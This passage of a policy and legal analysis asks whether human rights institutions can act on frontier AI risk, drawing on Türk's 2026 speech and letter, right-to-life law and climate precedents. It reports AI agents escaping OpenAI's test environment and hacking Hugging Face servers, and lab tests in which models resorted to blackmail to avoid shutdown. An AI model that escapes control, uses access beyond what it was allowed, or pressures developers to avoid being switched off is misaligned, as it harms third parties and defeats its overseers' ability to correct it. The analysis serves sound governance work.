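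GANHRI has already produced practical guidance on a global danger that lies partly in the future. GANHRI's *Two new tools to support NHRIs on digital transformation and environmental rights* (2026) describes a framework for monitoring the right to a healthy environment, which the institutions of Georgia, Malawi, Paraguay and Samoa tried out first. GANHRI and its partners made the framework because NHRIs had asked for practical help as environmental harm increased. A similar framework for frontier AI would probably need a similar request from members. They have at least a general reason to make one, because in April they promised to improve their ability to assess AI through training and "access to expertise", and asked OHCHR, UNDP and the EU for technical support.

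### OHCHR's report on due diligence

In June 2026 OHCHR's position was still close to GANHRI's. On 18 June it published a report for the Human Rights Council on states' duties to people when anyone designs, develops, sells or uses AI. Its central idea is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* lists the recommendations, which include impact assessments, independent audits, public registers of government AI and the right to have a person review an automated decision.

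The report's approach to harm is broader than the Australian Commission's test for AI-informed decisions, which requires an effect on an individual. OHCHR wanted due diligence to identify harm to groups and harm that builds up from many small causes. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) adds that this includes cumulative effects from "multiple AI agents", though it is unclear whether that means autonomous software or several systems operating in the same place.

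OHCHR also relied on the precautionary principle, under which governments should act on a serious danger before they have full proof of it. If nobody can reduce a risk enough, a state should refrain from using the system or ban the use altogether. If governments applied this rule to frontier models, it could stop a release. But OHCHR picked out law enforcement, borders, migration, welfare and the military, where a state uses AI on people.

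The rule also takes effect at deployment, which may be too late. If a model copies itself to an outside server while its developer is still testing it, the harm occurs before the model has been deployed for any use the rule could forbid. OHCHR did say that states must regulate developers, and that supervisors in higher-risk settings should be able to order independent audits. Such an audit might cover a laboratory's test procedures, but only if the law treated the model as high-risk before it was deployed for any use.

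### The escape from OpenAI's test environment

One such case became public in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped a supposedly controlled environment and broken into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said the agents had run code on dozens of the servers and gained full access to one (Katanich, 2026, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during testing.

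Hugging Face described a barrage of attacks that no human could have managed, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Fifteen US state attorneys general demanded that the evidence be kept, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

Nobody appears to have died or lost their livelihood, and the people in charge evidently regained control, so this was far from a catastrophe. But people warning human rights bodies about loss of control, who had previously had to rely mainly on laboratory tests and forecasts, could now cite a case in which an outside company's servers were compromised and the developer admitted what its agents did.

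The bookkeeper in Brisbane would still have had trouble with her complaint to the Australian Commission, since OpenAI is a private company on another continent, but she could have cited an actual event.

### What Türk had said before

In November 2025, Türk told a UN forum on business that AI without proper safeguards could become "a modern-day Frankenstein's monster", according to SpaceDaily. The threats he listed were to privacy, political participation, free expression and work, although Frankenstein is a story about an invention that escapes its maker. In February 2026, he spoke about inequality, bias and real-world harm at an AI summit in India (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*).

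That summer, in a speech that the United Nations transcribed, he compared AI with medicines. He said a new drug spends 10 to 15 years in trials and review before it reaches patients, and asked whether people were taking the same care with AI. The comparison suits frontier models well because it puts testing before release and the burden of proof on the company. His examples of harm on 7 July were again surveillance, disinformation, bias and harm to children, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *BM Komiseri Türk, yapay zekanın insanlara hizmet etmesini sağlamayı görev edindiklerini söyledi*.

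Other parts of the UN had gone further by then. In June its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that AI might do "catastrophic harm" by itself or in the hands of malicious people, as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). This warning covers both loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

### The speech of 7 September

Türk spoke for about half an hour at the opening of the Human Rights Council's autumn session, mostly about wars, repression and poverty. In the speech, *HRC 63*, Türk (2026) also said he agreed with industry insiders who feared "an existential risk to humanity" from advanced AI. He said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful".

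He then asked countries that host AI companies, and countries in their supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification of the companies' safety claims and much closer cooperation between the companies on security. He wanted "cast iron guarantees" before it was too late, and said he would write to the companies within days.

This puts the speech in the highest grade, met with recommendations, which none of the NHRI documents has reached. The grade is a slightly odd fit because Türk said very little about how the harm would come about. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* notes that he did not elaborate, but a spokeswoman said failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She also cited the Hugging Face incident as a sign that capabilities were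 advancing faster than safeguards. Both of Türk's examples concern loss of control, and he did not mention people using AI to build a weapon.

He did raise autonomous weapons earlier in the speech. He said he was horrified by reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians the month before, and joined calls to prohibit weapons that can kill without human involvement. GANHRI had much the same concern, although the institutions had asked for safeguards rather than a ban.

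Türk added frontier risk to OHCHR's existing agenda without replacing anything. He still asked governments to consider AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and complained that the freedom technology companies talk about is largely freedom to exploit people's data. NHRIs could also add frontier risk to their existing work, and the fear that catastrophic risk would push present harms aside is a poor reason not to.

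### What a red line would have to say

Others had asked for red lines before Türk did. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to create an independent body to enforce them. Governments had not done so when Türk spoke.

The EU's AI Act already bans social scoring and some kinds of facial recognition, among other things. As The Next Web points out, these bans cover what people do with AI. Türk's examples are about what an AI system does on its own, and are harder to turn into law.

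Suppose governments banned the release of any model that has tried to escape from a test. A careful company might see one attempt in 10,000 runs, and only because it had built a test that tempted the model to try. A less careful company that ran 100 tests would probably see none and could release its model, so the rule would punish the company that tested more thoroughly. A strict rule against blackmail would have the same problem. More than one laboratory has published tests in which models did something like blackmail, and such a rule might have kept some of those models off the market while allowing the release of others that nobody had tested properly.

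Independent verification would reduce the problem, because an outside body could run the same tests on every company's models. That body would also need to see the failed tests. According to The Next Web, the industry has resisted outside verification more consistently than anything else on Türk's list.

### The open letter of 14 September

Türk published his letter to governments as well as companies a week later. The Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) quotes his warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" that would affect generations to come.

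Türk explained the danger more fully in the letter than in the speech. He wrote that failures of AI agents, and systems deliberately built to cause disruption, could paralyse essential services, cut communications and destabilise critical infrastructure, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). The letter therefore touches on misuse as well as loss of control. Türk also stressed that AI was already doing harm. He wrote that essential services were moving to AI in ways that left marginalised people worse off, and that new surveillance tools were eroding privacy on a scale that might be irreversible.

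His requests to governments were also more specific. He said that states hosting the leading companies should require them to report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence. These states should also arrange for independent, technically competent inspectors to check what AI agents can do, with access to the models, documentation and test environments. Access to test environments would cover the testing stage, which OHCHR's precautionary rule in June had missed. An inspector with access to OpenAI's test environment might have noticed before July that it was not secure.

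Türk asked the companies to build a due diligence system for the whole sector, with agreed safety standards and independent monitoring. He said voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). He urged China and the United States, which he named as the leading countries, to align their rules so that companies could not gain by moving to the country with laxer rules. He thought unchecked AI threatened several rights, including those to life, food and health.

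| Text | Date in 2026 | Main concerns | What it asks of developers | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Readiness Toolkit | March | NHRIs' own computer systems | Not its subject | No grade |
| GANHRI statement | 1 April | Surveillance, profiling, automated decisions | Due diligence, regular assessment of high-risk systems | Silent |
| OHCHR report | 18 June | Discrimination, surveillance, state use of AI | Audits and impact assessments under national law | No grade |
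| Türk's speech | 7 September | Existential risk, concentration of power, jobs, democracy | Verification, cooperation on security | Met with recommendations |
| Türk's letter | 14 September | Existential risk, critical infrastructure, present harms | Incident reports, shared safety standards, access for inspectors | Met with recommendations |

The letter has a grade here, although it is known from news reports, because news coverage can show that a passage exists. The toolkit and the June report have no grade because grading them would require showing that a passage is missing, which news coverage cannot do.

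### Responses from companies, states and institutions

On 8 September, in the week between the speech and the letter, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Later that week, on 12 September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should keep developing AI but take the time to make sure their safeguards work, and he called for outside evaluation of models and for cooperation between companies and between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him.

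Amodei's essay came out before the letter, but it is a fair guide to what the leading companies were prepared to accept at the time. He and Türk wanted similar things on outside evaluation and differed mainly over compulsion. Türk welcomed the proposal but said governments still had to regulate, because no company should decide alone which risks everyone else must accept. If evaluation is voluntary, a company can also stop inviting the evaluator.

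Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that governments were already bringing competing proposals on AI to the same session of the Human Rights Council. In the general debate on Türk's speech, each speaker had 90 seconds and there were several wars to discuss. Some diplomats did not mention his warning. Germany's spoke about Russia and Sudan, and Denmark's spoke about attacks on journalists and activists. Morocco's included AI in a short list of emerging challenges, along with climate change and online hate speech, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *63rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026).

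In any case, the Council has no power to bind states, so the countries with the largest AI developers are free to ignore it.

The clearest evidence of whether national institutions responded to Türk's warning comes from Australia, where none of the commission's media releases from September to November was about it. Most of the other national publications on AI considered so far appeared before September, so they could not have responded.

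Türk did not ask NHRIs to do anything about AI in his speech. He described a new Global Alliance for Human Rights, whose name is easily confused with GANHRI's but which is meant to include governments, companies, charities, cities and artists. He gave it the task of promoting digital innovation "with the human face". If he wants NHRIs to take up frontier risk, OHCHR can reach them more easily through the annual meeting it co-hosts and the technical help they asked for in April.

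### Why Türk moved first

Timing explains part of the difference. GANHRI's members met three months before the Hugging Face incident became public, and Türk spoke afterwards. His statements from before July look much like theirs. He too had talked about bias, privacy and disinformation, and his office's June report discussed these subjects at greater length. The comparison will be fairer when GANHRI's members next agree on a text about AI.

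He also needed nobody's agreement. A High Commissioner can decide to warn of existential risk and publish a letter a week later. A statement by more than a hundred institutions takes far longer, and the reservations of a few members can weaken it. Individual NHRIs fall in between, because many have several commissioners who must approve a position. But Australia's Human Rights Commissioner responded to the prime minister's AI framework in a newspaper within a day, so some national officials can also move quickly.

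Jurisdiction also matters, because Türk has a worldwide remit and can write to a company in California as easily as to a government in Europe. A national commission that handles complaints against its own country's authorities is used to asking first whether a matter is within its jurisdiction. That check makes sense for investigations, but it need not limit what the commission gives advice on.

Türk was politically more secure than most heads of NHRIs. He was starting a second term and talked about his plans for the next four years, so he risked less by warning about runaway AI. He was also used to discussing large disasters. In the same speech, he discussed European heatwaves that had killed an estimated 35,000 people, according to Raja (2026), in *UN*.

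Technical expertise explains less of the difference between Türk and the NHRIs than one might expect. Türk is a lawyer, and he relied openly on what insiders had said. In July researchers at leading laboratories had written that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress at the frontier, as quoted by Fortune (2026), and some laboratories were asking governments to regulate them. Companies gain from describing their products as immensely powerful, which is a reason to doubt their forecasts and advertisements. It is a weaker reason to doubt an incident in which one company had to admit that its agents had broken into another's servers. An NHRI could have cited the same admission and the UN's scientific panel.

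Officials without an international remit could also speak out. On 3 September, four days before Türk's speech, the sponsors of American state laws on frontier AI safety called the recent incidents a "warning shot" and said that essential systems were at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue, according to the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The sponsors had already spent time on the subject and had laws to defend, so they were ready to comment when the news came. Most NHRIs would have had to read up on it first.

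## Whether human rights law gives these bodies grounds to act on frontier risk

In his September letter, Türk listed the right to life among the rights that unchecked AI threatens. Most NHRIs already monitor that right, so they may not need a new law to work on frontier risk. The legal argument has three steps:

1. States must protect people's lives against reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and individuals.
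2. Catastrophic misuse of an AI model, or loss of control over one, is a threat of this kind.
3. NHRIs may examine whether their states meet their human rights obligations, so they may examine what those states do about frontier risk.

The argument that human rights law gives these institutions grounds to act is strong for misuse of AI and weaker for loss of control. In both cases it shows only that an institution may take up the subject, not that it must choose this threat over others.

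### The duty to protect life

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. Its fullest official interpretation is *General comment No. 36*, which the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, adopted in 2018. Under this interpretation, the article bans killing by the state and also requires governments to exercise due diligence to protect people from private persons and companies. The Committee also says that a government can violate the right even if nobody dies.

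The Committee wrote this four years before ChatGPT's release and discussed AI only in connection with weapons, but several paragraphs are relevant to frontier risk.

| Paragraphs | What states should do, according to the Committee | Relevance to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 21 | Protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies | Covers private AI developers and people who misuse their models |
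| 22 | Make sure that companies based on their territory do not foreseeably endanger lives abroad | Covers a developer whose model causes deaths in another country |
| 26 | Plan for disasters, including "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services" | Covers an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or power stations |
| 62 | Protect the environment and pay due regard to the precautionary approach | Applies to AI only by analogy |
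| 65 | Keep autonomous weapons out of operation unless their use has been shown to be lawful | Covers weapons, but not civilian models |
| 66 | Stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to non-state actors | Covers a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon |

General comments do not bind states, although courts and human rights bodies often rely on them. The duty also leaves governments a good deal of choice, because the Committee asks for reasonable measures that "do not impose disproportionate burdens".

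A harder problem is that the treaty has least force in the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it creates no obligations to people abroad. China has signed but not ratified it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life is also part of customary international law, which binds every state. That is probably correct for the ban on arbitrary killing, but it is much less certain that customary law obliges states to regulate AI.

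The European Court of Human Rights has developed a similar duty through its cases. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. In 2004, the court found in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* that the state had violated the right to life. As Druzin and colleagues explain, the court expects governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether a public body or a private company runs them.

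These rules establish the duty the bookkeeper in Brisbane would need for a complaint against the Australian government. The Committee says a state must protect people from foreign corporations operating on its territory, and these corporations would probably include a company that sells access to its model there.

### Whether the danger is foreseeable

A government would find it hard to argue that catastrophic misuse of AI was unforeseeable, because the Bletchley signatories warned of it in 2023 and developers have since been unable to rule it out. States also already have a duty to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups. An NHRI would extend the law only slightly by asking whether its government had considered chatbots when carrying out that duty.

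Loss of control is more difficult because experts disagree about how serious the threat is. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in the Irish Times (2026), says that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible while others "think that such catastrophic outcomes are implausible". The duty can still apply even though an AI system is not a legal person, because the threat need not come from a human being. Druzin and colleagues point out that the European Court has applied the duty to natural disasters, and the UN Human Rights Committee has applied it to disease.

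An institution does not have to settle the dispute over extinction, because lesser failures of control are foreseeable. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers, and an AI agent that disabled a hospital's computers would threaten lives.

The timing of the threat may matter too. When the European Court considers whether the police should have protected a particular person, it asks whether they knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk". In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), it ruled against people living near a nuclear power station who wanted a court to hear their objections to its new licence, because they had not shown that the plant put them in specific and imminent danger.

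Druzin and colleagues argue that the law has since changed, and cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered how rising seas would affect a group of Torres Strait Islanders over the next 10 to 15 years. The case supports their argument less than they suggest. The islanders won on family life and minority culture but lost on the right to life, partly because the Committee thought Australia still had time to protect them. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from loss of control of AI, though in some forecasts that is much less than 10 years away.

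*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes the general claim more confidently, stating that people have a right, under international law and the laws of most states, to protection from catastrophic harm caused by AI. It is still cautious about liability, saying that a state's failure to protect civilians from killing by non-state actors "may, in some cases" be a violation.

### Acting before the science is settled

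Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to deal with scientific disagreement, and they describe versions of it that differ greatly in strength. The mildest version lets a government regulate despite uncertainty. World Trade Organization judges, for example, have accepted that a state may base its health rules on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

A more demanding version of the precautionary principle obliges the government to act. In an opinion on deep-sea mining, judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that states must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

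Under the strictest version of the precautionary principle, a company must prove that its product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues consider this logical for AI, because developers hold most of the information about their own models. But they accept that this version lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read the principle that way in 2010.

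The UN Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution only for the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that it should extend to AI because courts should interpret the right to life so that it works in practice. The argument is reasonable, but no international court appears to have accepted it yet. An NHRI can recommend regulation without relying on it, because an adviser only has to show that regulation would be lawful and sensible.

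The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is disputed, and that regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin also warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears will slow innovation.

McGinnis draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate, for which he recommends a large margin of safety at the lowest cost that will achieve it. Loss of control closely fits this exception. Waiting for better knowledge is also a poor plan if that knowledge might come from the accident itself, though the prospect of learning more is a good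 reason to prefer low-cost measures, such as incident reporting, to a ban.

### What an institution may monitor

Once the duty exists, an NHRI has fairly secure authority to ask about it, because the limits on complaints do not apply to advice. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote its own general comment on the right to life partly to guide NHRIs.

Neither the United States nor China has an accredited NHRI, so no such institution can examine how the two most important governments supervise their own developers. NHRIs elsewhere can ask only what their own governments do about foreign models, how they prepare for an emergency, and what they say in international negotiations.

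A government may also reasonably reply that it already has a system for addressing frontier risk. An EU member state can point to the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and Australia can point to its safety institute. Human rights law does not prescribe any particular system, so the institution would have to show that the existing one leaves a serious gap.

### The Philippine inquiry into fossil fuel companies

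The Philippine commission has tested how far an NHRI can go against a global danger that foreign companies helped to cause. Super Typhoon Haiyan killed at least 6,000 people in the Philippines in 2013. In September 2015, Greenpeace Southeast Asia and other groups and individuals asked the commission to investigate the world's largest investor-owned producers of fossil fuels and cement. They argued that the companies had contributed to climate change and so to violations of Filipinos' rights.

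According to the Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines' *National Inquiry on Climate Change Report* (2022), the companies objected that a human rights commission was not a court and could not hold hearings on liability, and that the constitution let it investigate only civil and political rights. Many also said that they did not operate in the Philippines. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines continues climate change inquiry* quotes Shell as saying that the commission was not "the right forum".

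These were serious objections, and Plantilla (2022), in *Human Rights Action on Climate Change*, observes that the petition appeared to exceed the commission's constitutional mandate. The commission answered that human rights are interdependent, and that the right to life is a civil and political right in any case. For the second point, it cited the paragraph on climate change in the UN's general comment on the right to life. It also said that no law barred it from learning about events abroad that harmed Filipinos.

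The commission accepted the petition in December 2015, three years before the general comment provided stronger legal support. No other NHRI had set a precedent, and the commissioners admitted that they lacked the money and staff for such a large case.

The Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines could not compel foreign companies to attend its climate change inquiry, so it sent invitations instead of summonses. Its *CHR concluded landmark inquiry on the effects of climate change* describes the process as a dialogue in which the petitioners still had to prove their claims. During 2018 the panel held 12 public hearings, eight in Manila and two each in New York and London. It heard 65 witnesses, received 239 documents and streamed the hearings online. The companies chose not to question any of the witnesses.

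GANHRI and the Asia Pacific Forum also helped the commission by submitting a brief in support of the petitioners, so the global alliance has backed an NHRI that tested the limits of its mandate in this way.

The Commission on Human Rights of the Philippines published its findings in May 2022. It relied on a study that traced 21.4 per cent of global emissions from fossil fuels and cement to the companies' products. It found that the industry had known of the danger since at least 1965, when a scientific panel warned the US president that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. The head of the American Petroleum Institute told members about that warning within days. The industry later paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the science, which the commission called "willful obfuscation".

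The commission could not order anyone to pay or to stop drilling, but claimants have since used its report in a lawsuit. In December 2025, survivors of Typhoon Odette, which killed more than 400 people in 2021, filed a claim against Shell at the High Court in London, according to Hausfeld's *Survivors of deadly Philippines ‘super typhoon’ take Shell to court*, an account by the claimants' lawyers. Global Voices' *Philippine typhoon survivors file historic case against oil giant* (2026) reports that about 103 people are suing and that they cite the commission's report. The inquiry helped to build the case, but ten years passed between the original petition and the claim.

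### KlimaSeniorinnen and the need for a victim

European judges instead based the duty to protect people from climate change on the right to respect for private and family life. An association of older Swiss women, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, and on 9 April 2024 they partly won. The judges found a violation of that right by 16 votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). They also found unanimously that Switzerland had denied access to a court.

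The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases* summarises the judgment as giving people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and quality of life. ENNHRI intervened in the case.

The rules on who can complain are less encouraging for frontier risk. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights kept its long-standing ban on *actio popularis*, a claim brought on behalf of the public by someone who is not personally affected. The court set an "especially high threshold" for individuals, who must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for protection. None of the four women who complained as individuals met this threshold.

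The association succeeded because the judges made separate rules for groups. A group can bring a climate case if it is lawfully established, exists to defend people against climate threats, and genuinely represents those affected. It does not have to prove that each member is a victim.

If the bookkeeper were in Europe, her individual claim would almost certainly fail, because she is no more exposed to an escaped model than anyone else. An association might do better, but the judges based their rule on the special features of climate change and might not extend it to AI. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* notes that the judgment's exact impact was still unclear more than a year later.

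This matters to an NHRI mainly if it wants to go to court. The judges' reasoning on the state's duty is still useful in a submission to parliament, where nobody has to prove that they are a victim.

### How far the comparison with climate change goes

Climate change and frontier AI risk both cross borders and come largely from private companies that most governments cannot control. The people who would suffer most may have had no contact with these companies. The companies also know things the public does not, through unpublished safety tests at AI laboratories and early research in the oil industry, although several AI laboratories have published alarming results themselves. The word "existential" is not new to human rights commissions, since Roberto Cadiz, who chaired the Philippine panel, called climate change "an existential issue" in 2018.

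The comparison is weakest on the science. The Philippine commission could take official notice of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which express broad agreement that humans are warming the planet. An NHRI studying loss of control could draw on a careful international report, but that report records disagreement on the central question, so the NHRI could describe the disagreement fairly but not treat the danger as established.

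Climate change is also doing measurable harm now. The typhoon survivors rely on research that estimates how much emissions strengthened a particular storm, according to an LSE commentary. The Philippine commission could visit places devastated by storms and interview residents. No known AI-assisted attack has killed people on a comparable scale, and no one can calculate an AI laboratory's share of the risk.

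Governments have also agreed on climate targets, which gives judges something to measure a country against. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges criticised Switzerland for failing to quantify its remaining emissions and for missing its own targets. No treaty sets an acceptable probability of losing control of an AI model. An NHRI could check whether a government has a process for assessing the danger, but it would have trouble saying what level of risk is acceptable.

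Misuse is easier to compare with other dangers that governments regulate without waiting for deaths, such as poorly guarded laboratories or stolen explosives, so institutions may not need the climate analogy for it.

The speed of AI development is a reason to act sooner. The Philippine inquiry took more than six years, which was tolerable for a danger that builds up over decades. AI models change substantially in a few months, so an inquiry that long would describe systems that nobody used any more.

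### The case for restraint

The best reason for NHRIs to stay out of frontier risk is that the victims of present harms have few other defenders. AI laboratories, safety institutes and well-funded charities already work on catastrophic risk. A person who loses a welfare payment because of faulty software may have only an ombudsman or a commission to turn to. If an institution has three people working on technology, moving one of them to frontier risk could leave such people with much less help.

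That is a strong argument against a large programme, but only a weak one against writing a paragraph or a letter. Groups that work on frontier risk also rarely ask how disabled people, prisoners or patients would fare in an emergency. Human rights bodies have traditionally been concerned with these people, who also have few defenders.

Another reason for caution is that commissions lack the expertise to check developers' claims themselves. More broadly, the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, argues that human rights should not have a monopoly on assessing harm from AI, because other approaches might provide more kinds of protection.

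A commission can ask how much danger the public should bear without running the tests itself. The Philippine commission had no climate scientists among its members. It added an outside expert to its panel and relied on published science.

Speculative dangers may also draw attention away from documented ones. A minister might talk about superintelligence to avoid discussing biased welfare software, and companies may prefer a debate about future models to one about the data they have already taken. Institutions can reduce this risk by raising both subjects together. IHRB, an institute that works on business and human rights, does this in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which names accidents, malicious use and loss of control and also insists that human rights must be central to AI governance. It is hard to know whether raising both would hold a minister's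 attention.

The objection that should trouble human rights lawyers most is that the state's response to frontier risk could itself threaten rights. Governments have often used emergencies to justify powers that they later kept. A government worried about biological weapons might order AI companies to scan every conversation and report suspicious users to the police. Somebody who asked a chatbot a private question about an infection could then end up on a watch list. The government might also ban the publication of model weights, restrict academic research, or classify all test results as secret.

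In *Coercive overreach, dilution, diversion*, Mavronicola warns against tying human rights protection too closely to criminal law. The concern applies to the proposal by Druzin and colleagues that states should investigate and prosecute those responsible when an AI system kills, although she is not writing about AI. Prosecution might make developers more careful, but it could also make engineers reluctant to report near misses.

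This danger is real, and it is a reason to involve NHRIs. Governments are already writing rules on frontier models, and safety institutes have no mandate to defend privacy or free expression. A human rights body can ask whether a measure is necessary and proportionate, whether it has an end date, and whether a less intrusive one would work. It can do this only if its staff understand the risk well enough to tell a reasonable precaution from an excuse. The UN Human Rights Committee also says that the guarantees of the right to life continue to apply in an emergency, so a government cannot suspend them in the name of saving lives.

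### What an institution could do now

The easiest action for these bodies is to write to their government. On 17 April 2026, Ireland's commission (IHREC) sent a letter, *Human rights and equality considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 programme* (2026), asking the government to include fundamental rights in the programme of an international AI summit planned for October. The letter required no investigation or technical staff. A similar letter could ask for a session on the right to life and the most capable models.

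An institution could also put questions to a safety institute or regulator and publish the replies. Useful questions would include:

- Which models on sale in this country have you tested for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and did you test them before release?
- Can you publish a worrying result without the company's consent?
- What result would lead you to advise ministers to restrict a model, and under which law could they do it?
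- Who would warn hospitals and power companies if an AI agent escaped its developer's control?

An institute might refuse to answer some of these questions for security reasons, but parliament would still learn something from the refusal about how much independent scrutiny there is.

Emergency planning is probably the best place to start, because the Committee already mentions massive cyberattacks and the work does not depend on any view about superintelligence. A commission could take one scenario, such as an attack that shuts down hospital computers for two weeks, and ask what would happen to people on dialysis or to prisoners who need daily medicine. If the government had no plan for them, the commission could recommend one, which would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI.

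Human rights institutions can also raise frontier risk with parliamentary committees. When the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the EHRC's chair about harms outside her remit, she could have said that a dangerous model could be released without approval from any British regulator, and that the right to life may require better protection. Institutions can also propose specific amendments, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a rule that outside inspectors must see failed tests.

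Institutions could also check whether their country's whistleblower law covers an employee who reports a danger that is not yet illegal. Many laws protect only people who report wrongdoing, and releasing a model that tried to escape in a test may not break any law. The Committee's general comment also says that states must protect human rights defenders against reprisals, and an institution could argue that this protection should cover such an employee. A European NHRI could do little for an engineer in California, but some AI companies there also have offices in European countries.

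A public inquiry would be the most ambitious step. A commission could keep it manageable by limiting it to whether the country is ready for a serious accident or attack involving advanced AI. The commission could hold a week of hearings with the safety institute, developers, public health officials, patients' groups and former laboratory staff, borrow an engineer from a university to check the technical passages, and publish a short report within six months.

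The commission could only invite companies based abroad, as the Philippine commission did. AI companies might be more willing to attend than the oil companies were, since several AI company leaders have publicly asked for outside evaluation. If they declined, the commission could put its questions on the record and proceed without them.

Finally, NHRIs can send their own reports when the UN Human Rights Committee reviews a country's record under the Covenant. A report could describe what the government does about frontier models and suggest questions for its representatives. The Committee, which wrote the general comment, could then say whether the comment's passage on foreseeable threats applies to AI. The Committee also reviews the United States, which has no NHRI, so civil society groups would have to raise the issue there.
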